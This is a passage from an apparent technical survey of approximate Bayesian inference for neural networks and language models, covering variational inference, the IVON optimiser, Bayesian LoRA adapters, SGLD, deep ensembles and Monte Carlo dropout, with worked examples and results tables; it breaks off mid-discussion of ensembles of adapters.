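Variational inference starts by choosing a simple family of distributions and then looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence from q to the posterior, which is the average of log q(w) − log p(w | D) under q. Replacing p(w | D) by Bayes's rule gives

KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[ −log p(D | w) ] + KL(q ‖ p) + log p(D)

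where E_q means the average over weights drawn from q, and p is the prior. The last term, the logarithm of the evidence, doesn't depend on q, so the search can ignore it. What remains is the expected loss plus the divergence from the prior. Since a KL divergence is never negative, minus this sum is never greater than log p(D), which is why the literature calls it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

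The two terms pull the spread in opposite directions. Suppose there is one weight, L has constant curvature H, and q has standard deviation s. The part of the objective that depends on s is

½ H s² − log s

The first term grows with s because a wider q puts more probability on worse weights. The second penalises a q that is too narrow. The minimum is at s² = 1/H, the same variance that Laplace gives.

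When the curvature isn't constant, the two methods differ. The best variational Gaussian q is centred where the average slope under q is zero, and its variance is one over the average curvature. For the log-odds of the coin after three heads, the slope of L is 5θ − 4, so the average of θ under q must be 4/5. The variational forecast is therefore 0.8, which is the exact answer, whereas Laplace gave 0.75. The fitted Gaussian has mean 1.77 and variance 1.54, which are also closer than Laplace's to the exact values of 1.83 and 1.93. The forecast is exact because the coin's likelihood is simple, and this doesn't carry over to networks.

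Most variational methods for large networks use a diagonal, or mean-field, Gaussian, which ignores covariances, like the diagonal Laplace approximation, and has only one peak. If the posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks, a q that matches one of them perfectly has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, however different the predictions at the other peak are. A single Gaussian wide enough to cover both peaks puts probability on the bad weights between them, which usually makes the divergence much larger.

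Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, tried to avoid this tendency by replacing the KL divergence with an objective that matches the gradient of log q to the gradient of the log-posterior at sampled weights. Kim fine-tuned ViT-L-32, an image network with 305 million weights, on four small image datasets, using a diagonal Gaussian over the weights and a prior centred on their pretrained values. In the table, the error and ECE are averages over the four datasets, while the time and memory are for the dataset of pet photographs only.

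| Method | Error | ECE | Seconds per step | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 27.3% | not reported | 0.20 | 2.1 GB |
| Laplace | 27.4% | 0.104 | not reported | not reported |
| Standard variational inference | 26.6% | 0.118 | 0.30 | 6.9 GB |
| Kim's method | 26.1% | 0.047 | 0.43 | 2.3 GB |

The better calibration likely comes from a better-fitted spread. It can't come from covering more peaks, because a diagonal Gaussian has only one peak whatever the objective. Kim attributes the gain to better convergence.

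### The IVON optimiser

Shen and colleagues set out to show that variational training can give large networks both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates, using an optimiser they call Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). Until recently, many researchers thought these two goals were incompatible, because direct gradient descent on the variational objective gave worse accuracy than ordinary training.

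Developers usually train language models with AdamW. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient and a running average of its square, and it divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of the step. IVON has almost the same structure. For each weight it keeps a mean m, an average gradient g and a curvature estimate h. Let ℓ be the average loss per example, δ the strength of weight decay, α the learning rate, and λ a number normally equal to the number of training examples N. The spread starts at σ = 1/√(λ(h+δ)). Each training step then does the following for every weight:

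1. Sample the weights: w = m + σz, where z is a fresh draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Take the gradient of the loss on a minibatch, ĝ = ∇ℓ(w), at the sampled weights instead of at m.
3. Estimate the curvature: ĥ = ĝ × (w − m)/σ².
4. Average the gradient: g ← β₁g + (1−β₁)ĝ.
5. Average the curvature: h ← β₂h + (1−β₂)ĥ + ½(1−β₂)²(h−ĥ)²/(h+δ).
6. Correct for the fact that g started at zero: ḡ = g/(1−β₁ᵗ), where t is the number of steps so far.
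7. Update the mean: m ← m − α(ḡ + δm)/(h+δ).
8. Update the spread: σ ← 1/√(λ(h+δ)).

Step 3 estimates the curvature of the loss. If the loss has curvature H, the gradient at w is the gradient at m plus H(w − m). Multiplying this by (w − m)/σ² and averaging over the random draws gives H, because the first term averages to zero and the second to H. The optimiser can therefore estimate the curvature from noise that the Bayesian objective already requires, without computing a second derivative.

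A single estimate is very noisy, though. For example, the loss (w − 0.9)² has a curvature of 2. With m = 1 and σ = 0.01, a draw of z = 1.5 gives w = 1.015, a gradient of 0.23 and a curvature estimate of 34.5, while a draw of z = −1.5 gives an estimate of −25.5. β₂ must therefore be very close to one. Shen and colleagues mention 0.99995, which averages over roughly the last 20,000 steps.

The last term in step 5 keeps the negative estimates from making h+δ negative, which would leave it without a real square root in step 8. If u = (1−β₂)(ĥ−h)/(h+δ), step 5 multiplies h+δ by 1 + u + u²/2, which is never below one half. So h+δ can shrink but can't reach zero.

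Step 7 divides the gradient by the curvature, as in Newton's method for finding a minimum. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) notes that one difference from Adam, the optimiser that AdamW modifies, is the lack of a square root. Like AdamW, the optimiser needs one gradient per update and stores two extra numbers per weight. The spread takes no extra memory because it is computed from h.

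### How much of the gain the mean keeps

Shen and colleagues trained three GPT-2 models from scratch on 49.2 billion tokens of web text. They measured perplexity, which is one over the typical probability a model gives the correct next token, so lower is better.

| Weights | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

For the largest model, the typical probability of the correct token was about 3 percent higher with IVON than with AdamW. The gain is small, and some of it could come from tuning, since the team took AdamW's settings from earlier work but searched for IVON's on a smaller model. Still, the result shows that variational training can match ordinary training at this size. Averaging predictions over sampled weights lowered the perplexity further, but only with more than eight samples.

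The experiment on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in a thousand classes, separates the effect of the training from the effect of the averaging. All four rows use a ResNet-50.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.16% | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.63% | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean only | 77.30% | 0.035 |
| IVON, average of 64 samples | 77.46% | 0.022 |

The mean is a point estimate, so deploying it alone takes the same compute as running an ordinary network. Measured against SGD, the stronger of the two baselines, the mean kept about four-fifths of the full average's accuracy gain (0.67 of 0.83 points) but only about a fifth of its calibration gain. Measured against AdamW, it kept 93 percent of the accuracy gain and 70 percent of the calibration gain.

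The share of the improvement that comes from the mean alone varies between networks. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 0.113 with SGD, 0.152 with the IVON mean and 0.021 with the average, so the mean alone was worse calibrated than SGD. For a deeper network on a reduced version of ImageNet, the ECE was 0.176 with SGD, 0.053 with the mean and 0.049 with the average, so the mean alone gave almost all of the improvement.

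Why would the mean be more accurate than weights from ordinary training? For small σ, the expected loss is approximately

ℓ(m) + ½ × (sum over weights of σ² × curvature)

so training with noise favours places where the loss is flat. Shen and colleagues think this explains part of the gain, since other methods that look for flat minima also tend to improve test accuracy. If that is right, much of the benefit of variational training doesn't require anyone to keep a posterior once training is over.

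Cong and colleagues saw the same division in their experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, where they also set to zero the 10 percent of trained weights with the largest variance. The IVON mean raised average accuracy from 79.5 to 80.8 percent and lowered the ECE from 0.187 to 0.133. Averaging over ten samples lowered the ECE further, to 0.101, and left accuracy at 80.7 percent. With another variational method, BLoB, sampling lowered the ECE from 0.109 to 0.054 but reduced accuracy by 1.7 points.

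A 2021 competition also provides some evidence of how close these Gaussians come to the real posterior. It scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior, which the organisers had computed on hundreds of TPUs. An early version of IVON won both tracks, using a mixture of five separately trained Gaussians rather than a single Gaussian.

### Distributions over adapters

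An alternative to a crude distribution over all the weights is a better one over a few of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this convenient. It leaves a layer's pretrained weight matrix W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the change to the layer:

W = W₀ + BA

If the layer has d inputs and n outputs, A is r × d and B is n × r, where the rank r is small. With r = 8, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million.

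A Bayesian adapter has a posterior over A, B or both, and treats W₀ as known. That makes the problem much smaller, but it leaves out the uncertainty about whatever pretraining failed to determine. If the pretraining text mentioned a birthday only three times, the adapter's posterior doesn't reflect how little evidence there was. The smaller posterior is still complicated, because multiplying B by any invertible 8 × 8 matrix and A by that matrix's inverse leaves BA unchanged. Each layer therefore has 64 directions in which the data have no effect on the adapter's posterior.

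Laplace-LoRA, from 2024, was the first widely used Bayesian adapter method. The developer trains an adapter in the ordinary way, makes another pass through the data to estimate the Kronecker-factored curvature, and applies the linear approximation at prediction time. For each question, this gives a Gaussian over the scores of the possible answers. The method samples scores from this Gaussian, converts them to probabilities and averages those probabilities. It needs the derivative of every score with respect to every adapter weight, which is manageable for four answer letters but, as Cong and colleagues point out, can be prohibitive for a full vocabulary.

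BLoB, also from 2024, learns a diagonal Gaussian over A during fine-tuning and keeps a single value for each entry of B. The adapter grows by about 40 percent because every entry of A has a variance as well as a mean.

Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, reduced the random part much further. Their method, ScalaBL, inserts a short vector s between the two matrices:

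W = W₀ + B × diag(s) × A

Only s is random, while A and B remain point estimates. Because s has one entry per rank, a rank-8 adapter has eight means and eight variances per layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, ScalaBL adds 912 parameters, compared with 1.6 million for BLoB. For the version with 32 billion weights, it adds 2,064, half of them variances, so the probability distribution covers only 1,032 numbers.

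The usefulness of such a small distribution agrees with the regression experiments of Sharma and colleagues, in which predictions on ordinary test data stopped improving after only part of the network was random. The table shows averages over six sets of multiple-choice questions. For the ensemble, the team trained three adapters separately in the ordinary way.

| Method | ECE, 7B | ECE, 32B | Accuracy, 32B |
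|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary adapter | 0.101 | 0.051 | 93.1% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.090 | 0.041 | 93.3% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.155 | out of memory | out of memory |
| BLoB | 0.037 | 0.040 | 92.6% |
| ScalaBL | 0.040 | 0.044 | 92.4% |

On the smaller model, BLoB and ScalaBL removed more than half of the calibration error, and the ensemble barely helped. On the larger model, the ordinary adapter was already much better calibrated, and the ensemble did about as well as the two variational methods. The ensemble had the lowest ECE on four of the six question sets and the highest average accuracy. BLoB's slightly better average ECE comes from a single set, a small version of Winogrande with 640 training examples. The ensemble has three times as many trained parameters as one adapter, 28.9 million against 9.6 million.

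Laplace-LoRA ran out of memory on the 32-billion-parameter model, exceeding the 80 gigabytes of an A100 chip even with the base model stored at 8 bits per weight and questions processed one at a time. On the 7-billion-parameter model its calibration was unreliable. It was severely underconfident on two question sets, which account for its poor average. On the other four it was better calibrated than the ordinary adapter, and on three of those it was also much better calibrated than the ensemble.

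### Temperature scaling and the size of the dataset

Temperature scaling can also make a fine-tuned model less confident, with much less computation than a Gaussian approximation. It divides all of the model's scores by one number, chosen on held-out examples, before turning them into probabilities. It involves no posterior and never changes which answer ranks highest.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested whether Bayesian adapters beat temperature scaling in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. They ran the main methods on models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and found temperature scaling very competitive with BLoB on the usual kind of benchmark. They recommend it to anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier and can collect a validation set. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because several of them had developed ScalaBL a year earlier, and it counts against their own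 method.

They also argue that the usual benchmarks are a weak test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 percent. The base model already answered most questions correctly, so the "Bayesian fine-tuning" amounted to a computationally intensive way of adjusting its confidence. On a new task, matching graphs to their equations, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.3 to 96.6 percent.

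The benefit of a posterior also depended on the amount of training data. Winogrande comes in nested training sets of increasing size. On the small ones, Bayesian adapters had better uncertainty scores than point estimates, but as the training set grew, all the methods converged to about the same performance. The one-epoch argument gives reason to expect this, as does the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, at least for the directions that the data determine.

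Bayesian adapters did best when the model had to select its own training examples. In this active-learning test, a model starts with ten labelled examples and repeatedly selects ten more to be labelled. The Bayesian versions selected the examples on which their posterior samples disagreed most. This disagreement is the epistemic part of the entropy split described earlier. The point estimates could only select the examples with the least certain predictions, which include ambiguous questions. On the graph-matching task, every Bayesian method except Laplace reached a better test loss than the point estimates. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace suffered from poor curvature estimates because it had so few examples.

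Results on damaged inputs were less clear. When the team added heavy noise to medical images, ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers, while the Bayesian ones became more uncertain. But temperature scaling was again competitive.

Some newer methods barely use Bayes's rule to set the spread. Training-free Bayesianization, from 2025, takes a finished adapter and searches for the most Gaussian noise it can add before performance on a reference dataset drops by more than a chosen amount. This gives a sensible measure of robustness, and the method performed well in the benchmark. But the result may not resemble the posterior, because the spread depends on how large a drop the developer chooses to allow.

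### Larger models since 2025

In June 2025, Samplawski and colleagues described their 32-billion-parameter model as the largest Bayesian language model to date. Later experiments improved the methods more than they increased the scale. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. Its adapter adds about 420,000 parameters, takes about 1.2 times as long to train as an ordinary one, and reduced the ECE by up to 84 percent. *BaLoRA* (2026) makes the amount of noise depend on the input, and its average output equals that of an ordinary adapter. A developer can therefore merge the mean into the base model and serve it without extra computation, but loses the uncertainty estimates.

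Variational pretraining from scratch has stayed limited to small models. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) again used the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and added a correction to IVON that reduces gradient noise. Perplexity improved, but training did not get faster, and tripling the minibatch size gave about the same result.

The biggest step for a distribution over a whole network came in fine-tuning. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) used IVON on two language models with 7 billion weights each. They used the posterior to explore during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces successful attempts. The standard method compares 16 attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing if all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong. Their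 best variant draws four sets of weights from the Gaussian and makes four attempts with each, so that the attempts differ more.

On six mathematics benchmarks, the average score rose from 43.0 to 44.0 percent for one model and from 45.4 to 46.9 percent for the other. These gains are modest, and each score has a standard error of about 0.4 to 0.5 points. Memory use was the same as with AdamW, but each step took about 1.5 times as long, mainly because existing software is slow at generating text from several sets of weights.

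This Gaussian is probably only loosely related to the posterior. The reward is not a likelihood, and in a Bayesian calculation λ would equal the number of training examples, but here it was 10^9 or 10^10 for about 17,000 problems. At a λ of 10^8, which allows more noise, the best variant collapsed and scored zero.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested whether the spread learned during supervised fine-tuning was useful in reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on about 2 million examples, fewer than 8 percent of the curvature estimates had moved more than 10 percent from their shared starting value. Starting reinforcement learning with those estimates instead of that value made no clear difference. Learning the spread during reinforcement learning did matter, because scores fell below those of the standard method when fixed noise of the same overall size replaced it. They suggest that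 a longer first stage, or variational pretraining, might produce a more informative spread, but they did not have the compute to try either.

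## Minibatches, sampling and ensembles as stand-ins for the posterior

A Gaussian approximation stores a spread for every weight. Several methods instead try to use the randomness already present in training, which comes from the choice of minibatches and the random starting weights. They work only if this randomness produces weights distributed roughly like the posterior, and in ordinary training it usually doesn't.

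### What a minibatch step approximates

The logarithm of the posterior is a sum, with one term for the prior, one for each training example and a constant. To estimate its gradient from a minibatch of n of the N examples, a computer adds up the gradients of their terms, multiplies the total by N/n and adds the gradient of the log-prior. The estimate is correct on average, but it gives the slope at only one setting of the weights. An exact update multiplies the probability of every setting by the likelihood of each example once, and the order of the examples doesn't affect the result. A training step moves a single setting, and the final weights depend on the order of the data, the step size and when the developer stops.

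One head and one tail are enough to show the effect of order. From a uniform prior, the exact posterior is Beta(2,2) and the predicted probability of heads is 0.5, whichever came first. Gradient steps on the log-odds, starting from even odds with a learning rate of 1, give the later toss more weight, so the prediction is 0.47 after a head then a tail and 0.53 after a tail then a head.

Stopping time matters because each extra pass counts the same data again. With a learning rate of 1, ten gradient passes over three heads give a forecast of 0.97, about what an exact learner would forecast after thirty heads.

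Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, uses a general formula for the effect of order. Let g_A and H_A be the gradient and the Hessian of the loss on minibatch A at the starting weights, and likewise for B. A step on A moves the weights by −η g_A, which changes the gradient on B by about −η H_B g_A. Swapping the two steps therefore changes the final weights by

w(A then B) − w(B then A) ≈ η² × (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

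For the coin, the gradients are −0.5 for a head and 0.5 for a tail, and both curvatures are 0.25, so the formula predicts a gap of −0.25η² in log-odds. At η = 0.1 that is −0.0025, which matches the actual gap. Smaller steps make order matter much less, because the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate. But it doesn't vanish, so *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats the order of the data as a form of memory.

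### Traces of training order in language models

Trained language models retain a record of the order in which their data arrived, whereas an exact posterior does not. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this record to test whether one model derives from another. The test takes a random sample of the original model's training texts and computes the rank correlation between the probability the suspect model assigns to each text and the text's position in the original training run. If the developer shuffled the texts and the two models are unrelated, any correlation is due to chance.

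The test covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training order is public. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The correlation was small, though, typically between 0.001 and 0.1 in the original models. The order of the first pass was still detectable in an OLMo model after another 544 billion tokens of training. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found strong evidence that the developers of one popular Pythia model had trained it on a different version of the data from the one they documented.

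The trace is much stronger when a developer presents datasets one after another. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions in turn, with five epochs on each. The questions were about famous people whose names had been replaced with random aliases. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, could tell aliases in the first set from aliases in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, even for aliases the probe had not been trained on. Another 30 epochs on all six sets mixed together lowered the accuracy to about 63 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The activations also reflected the length of training, since 15 epochs on one set instead of five moved its aliases further in the "recent" direction.

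Sweeney tested whether the order of training on two data sources can be recovered from a model's weights. Two models each took one small step on each source, in opposite orders. Projecting the difference between their weights onto the formula's prediction correctly identified which model had been trained in which order in 92 percent of cases, across four language models. The test requires both models and both data sources, and the signal fades with further training.

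None of this is strong evidence about whether order affects what a model can do. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested several orderings of pretraining text on models with 14 to 410 million weights. One ordering raised accuracy on one kind of question syntax by about 9 percentage points on average, though not in the largest model, and no ordering gave a general improvement. For shuffled pretraining data, order looks like a minor source of error compared with keeping only one setting of the weights. Order is harder to dismiss in the later stages of training, where the developer chooses the order of the datasets and the last one has the most influence.

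### Langevin sampling with minibatches

A small change to the training step turns it into a sampler. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, add random noise to each minibatch step. In the form given by The Typical Set, a site of mathematical notes, the update is

w ← w + (ε/2) × [ ∇log p(w) + (N/n) × Σ ∇log p(x | w) ] + ξ

where the sum runs over the minibatch, ε is the step size, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance ε for every weight. With the right balance between gradient and noise, the weights visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

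HMC gets that balance exactly right with an accept-or-reject step, but the step requires a pass over the whole dataset, which defeats the purpose of minibatches. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) omits this step, so it has errors from both the finite step size and the randomness of the minibatch.

A case with one weight shows how large they are. Suppose there are 50,000 observations and the posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1. If every step uses the full dataset and ε = 0.01, the chain settles into a distribution with variance 1/(1 − ε/4) = 1.0025, so the finite step hardly matters. With minibatches of 100, the gradient estimate has a variance of N/n = 500, and the chain's variance becomes

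(1 + 500ε/4) / (1 − ε/4) = 2.26

The sampler now reports more than twice the correct variance. Reducing ε to 0.0001 brings it down to 1.01.

Small steps help because the added noise has variance ε, while the minibatch noise contributes 125ε². When ε is above 0.008, the minibatch noise is larger and the algorithm behaves like a noisy optimiser. Below that, the added noise is larger. Welling and Teh start with large steps, shrink them, and collect samples only after the step size has fallen below a threshold of this kind.

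Duffield and colleagues explain that removing the bias entirely requires step sizes that shrink so that their squares have a finite sum while the steps themselves sum to infinity. A schedule of 1/t meets both conditions. But the chain slows down as the steps shrink, and successive samples become nearly identical. Anyone with limited compute has to stop early or keep a constant step size, and accept some bias.

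Duffield and colleagues also describe ordinary training and posterior sampling as the same update rule at different temperatures. The noise added to each step has variance 2ηT, where η is the learning rate and T is the temperature. When the loss is an average over N examples, setting T = 1/N targets the posterior, and setting T = 0 gives ordinary gradient descent.

For a large language model, 1/N is so close to zero that Langevin noise has little effect on training. The Instella-MoE run used 7.1 trillion tokens and 423,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, the noise would move a typical weight by about 0.00001 over the whole run. In a direction that the data leave undetermined, the posterior is as wide as the prior. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise would need more than 800,000 runs of that length to spread the weights that far. Langevin noise adds little computation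 to each step, but exploring such directions would take far more steps than training does.

### Does ordinary SGD already sample from the posterior?

Minibatch noise is unwelcome in SGLD, but it also keeps the weights moving when nobody adds any other noise. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei argued in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) that SGD with a constant learning rate is therefore an approximate sampler. Their analysis assumes that:

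- the weights stay near one minimum, where the loss is quadratic;
- the minibatch noise is Gaussian, with the same covariance throughout that region;
- the learning rate is small enough to treat the steps as continuous motion.

For a single weight, let H be the curvature of the average loss and C the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. SGD with minibatches of n examples then settles into a distribution with variance ηC/(2nH). The posterior has variance 1/(NH). The two match when

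η = 2n / (NC)

so a developer could in principle choose a learning rate that makes SGD sample from the posterior. When the model describes the data correctly, C equals H, and at this rate the weight takes about half an epoch to forget where it was. One pass over the data would give roughly one independent sample, which is very little work by the standards of HMC.

With more than one weight, a single learning rate can't match the posterior variance in every direction. Suppose there are two directions with curvatures of 100 and 1, and again C = H. The posterior variances are 0.01/N and 1/N, but SGD has the same variance in both directions because the steep direction's stronger pull towards the minimum cancels the effect of its noisier gradients. The learning rate that minimizes the KL divergence used by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei gives a variance of about 0.02/N, which is twice the correct variance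 in the steep direction and a fiftieth of it in the flat one.

In a completely flat direction, the failure is total. The weights attached to the black corner pixels in the handwritten-digit example get no minibatch noise at all, so SGD with weight decay holds them at zero instead of spreading them as widely as the prior. The uncertainty that SGD misses is exactly the kind that matters on unfamiliar inputs. (In that example, missing it happened to help.)

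Rescaling the gradients can correct for uneven noise if the developer knows the noise's covariance, but for a large network that is as hard to store as the posterior's covariance. The other assumptions don't hold well either. A network's loss has many minima and curved valleys, and the noise changes as the weights move. Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of a run, which removes the noise needed for sampling, and they keep only the final weights. A language model's final weights are therefore better understood as an optimiser's output than as a draw from the posterior.

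### Adam's squared gradients as a rough precision

Adam and AdamW keep more information than plain SGD, including a running average of each weight's squared gradient:

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) ĝ²

This number resembles a diagonal entry of the empirical Fisher matrix, one common estimate of the loss curvature that the Laplace approximation needs. Duffield and colleagues define the matrix as the average, over the training data, of the outer product of each example's gradient with itself, so its diagonal contains the average squared gradient for each weight. Multiplying a diagonal entry by N gives an estimate of the precision that the data contribute for that weight.

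For the coin after 399 heads and 99 tails, the average squared gradient in log-odds is 0.16, the same as the curvature. After three heads, with the forecast at 0.8, the average squared gradient is 0.04, while the curvature is still 0.16. The average squared gradient is therefore a good estimate of the curvature when there is plenty of data and the model fits it, but can be badly off otherwise.

Adam divides by the square root of v, though, and a precision would call for v itself. Aitchison proposed an explanation in *Bayesian Filtering Unifies Adaptive and Non-adaptive Neural Network Optimization Methods* (2020). A Bayesian filter, such as the Kalman filter, tracks a quantity that moves between observations. The best value of one weight does move during training, because all the other weights are changing. Suppose this drift adds q to the weight's variance σ² at every step, while each minibatch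 adds G, the typical squared gradient, to its precision. The two effects balance when

σ² ≈ √(q/G)

A filter moves each weight by the weight's variance times the gradient g. With drift, that variance is proportional to 1/√G, where G is the running average of the squared gradient, so the step is proportional to g/√G, as in Adam. Without drift, precision would keep accumulating and the steps would shrink towards zero.

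The derivation makes Adam look less arbitrary, but v is still a poor record of a posterior:

- Adam squares the average gradient of a minibatch instead of averaging the squares of the individual gradients. Near a minimum the individual gradients mostly cancel, so doubling the minibatch roughly halves v, although the posterior hasn't changed.
- With β₂ = 0.95, a common choice for language models, v covers only about the last 20 steps. In a run of 423,000 steps, nearly everything the model learned from has dropped out of it.
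- It has one number per weight, so it ignores covariance between weights, as every diagonal method does.

The IVON optimiser avoids some of these problems because it estimates curvature directly and scales it by the size of the dataset.

The running averages do affect training. Sweeney cites an earlier result that optimiser state like AdamW's makes the effect of swapping two steps proportional to η instead of η², which is much larger when the learning rate η is small. Continuing a run exactly as its developer would have therefore requires these averages as well as the weights. Developers usually leave them out when they publish a model. Together, the two averages contain twice as many numbers as the weights, and they aren't used to make predictions.

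### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble gets its variety from repetition. A developer trains the same network several times, with different random starting weights and a different order of the data, and averages the predicted probabilities:

p(y | x) ≈ (1/J) × [ p(y | x, w₁) + ... + p(y | x, w_J) ]

The averaged prediction of a deep ensemble of J networks looks like a Bayesian model average with J samples, but researchers have had a surprisingly heated dispute over whether it is one. Deep ensembles became popular as a non-Bayesian rival to variational inference, and their better results led many people to conclude that Bayesian methods didn't work for neural networks.

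In *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Wilson and Izmailov (2021) argue that the success of deep ensembles is not evidence against Bayesian inference if ensembles come closer to the exact posterior's predictions than methods labelled Bayesian do. With a budget of 10 to 100 networks, they say, the aim should be to estimate the integral in the model average as well as possible, and random draws from the posterior may not be the best way to do it. Networks from different valleys of the loss make different predictions, while samples from one Gaussian around one minimum make nearly the same ones. In a small regression problem with an HMC reference, each extra ensemble member brought the predictions closer to HMC's, while extra samples from a variational Gaussian helped very little.

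They also answer objections to calling ensembles Bayesian. Critics point out that an ensemble doesn't converge to the posterior however many members it has, but neither does a Laplace approximation or a variational Gaussian, and those are still called Bayesian. They answer the complaint that an ensemble lacks a prior by saying that training with weight decay has one.

Wilson and Izmailov's reply about equal weighting is weaker. A true model average weights each solution by its share of the posterior, and they expect those shares to be nearly equal because the solutions have similar losses and similar geometry. But a region's share depends on its volume, and in high dimensions a small difference in width makes a huge difference in volume. If one region around a ResNet-20 solution were 0.1 percent wider than another in each of its 270,000 directions, its volume would be about 10^117 times as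 large. Similar geometry is therefore not enough to make the weights nearly equal. Equal weighting is a practical choice that has to be justified by how well it predicts.

Small training details, such as weight decay, also determine whether an ensemble's disagreement reflects uncertainty. In the earlier regression example, there are two weights with prior variance 1, and all ten observations are at the input (1, 1). Gradient descent without weight decay changes only the sum of the weights and leaves their difference at its starting value. If the starting weights are drawn from the prior, the ensemble's predictions at (1, −1) have a variance of 2, which matches the posterior. At (1, 1) the members all agree, so the variance is 0, while the posterior variance is 0.095. With weight decay and training to convergence, every member reaches the same minimum, so the variance is 0 at both inputs,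 even though the data give no information about the output at (1, −1).

Duffield and colleagues suggest fixing this by adding Langevin noise to each member's training, which makes each member a separate sampler. The members then eventually converge to draws from the posterior, although this can take a very long time if the posterior has well-separated peaks.

### How close the stand-ins come to HMC

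Izmailov and colleagues used the HMC results on CIFAR-10 as a reference for methods that need less compute, and compared them on two measures. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method's top answer matches HMC's. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the method's class probabilities and HMC's, averaged over images, so 0 means identical predictions. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two, which gives about the best score any method could get.

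| Method | Agreement, clean images | Total variation, clean images | Agreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% |
| SGLD, cyclical steps with momentum | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% |
| One SGD network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% |

The ensemble came much closer to HMC than the mean-field Gaussian did, and about as close as plain SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble beat SGLD on total variation for clean images, but in their figures it is slightly worse. The best minibatch sampler repeatedly raises its step size to explore and then lowers it to sample.

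Agreement on clean images is a lenient test, since two accurate classifiers agree whenever both are right. With accuracies of 89.6 and 88.5 percent, HMC and the ensemble had to agree on at least 78 percent of the clean images. On the corrupted images, which are a more revealing test, the ensemble gave a different answer from HMC about a fifth of the time and was six points more accurate. That improvement came from images where the ensemble departed from the posterior. The success of ensembles on unfamiliar inputs therefore isn't evidence for Bayesian averaging, though Wilson and Izmailov are right that the success of ensembles doesn't count against it.

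I would not read too much into the label in any case.

### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network several times with different units switched off, and averages the results. Gal and Ghahramani proposed it in 2016 and interpreted it as a form of variational inference. According to *Flowing with Confidence* (de Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues, 2026), averaging k predictions takes k trained networks and k runs per input with an ensemble, but only one trained network and k runs with Monte Carlo dropout.

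The spread of dropout's predictions depends more on the dropout rate than on the data. Suppose a prediction is a single weight w times an input of 1, and dropout removes that input 10 percent of the time and scales it up the rest of the time to keep the average right. The prediction then has a variance of w² × 0.1/0.9. If w is 1, the standard deviation is 0.33, whether after ten observations or a billion. After a billion, an exact posterior would have narrowed almost to a point. Wilson and Izmailov make the general version of this criticism. It implies that ensembles behave more like a posterior in this respect than dropout does, even though people call dropout Bayesian and ensembles non-Bayesian.

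Monte Carlo dropout is also poorly suited to current language models. It works best on a network trained with dropout, and Komatsuzaki found that dropout only slows down single-epoch training.

### Ensembles for post-training

Training several large language models from scratch is expensive, so recent work builds ensembles out of adapters that share one frozen base model. Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, start from the observation that nothing coordinates the members of an ordinary ensemble as samples from a posterior. They train M LoRA adapters together, with a loss for each example of

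−(1/α) × log [ (1/M) × Σ p_i^α ]

where p_i is the probability that adapter i gives to the correct response. As α approaches 0, this becomes the average of the adapters' separate losses, as in variational inference. At α = 1, it is the loss of their averaged prediction, so an adapter can do badly on an example if another one covers it.

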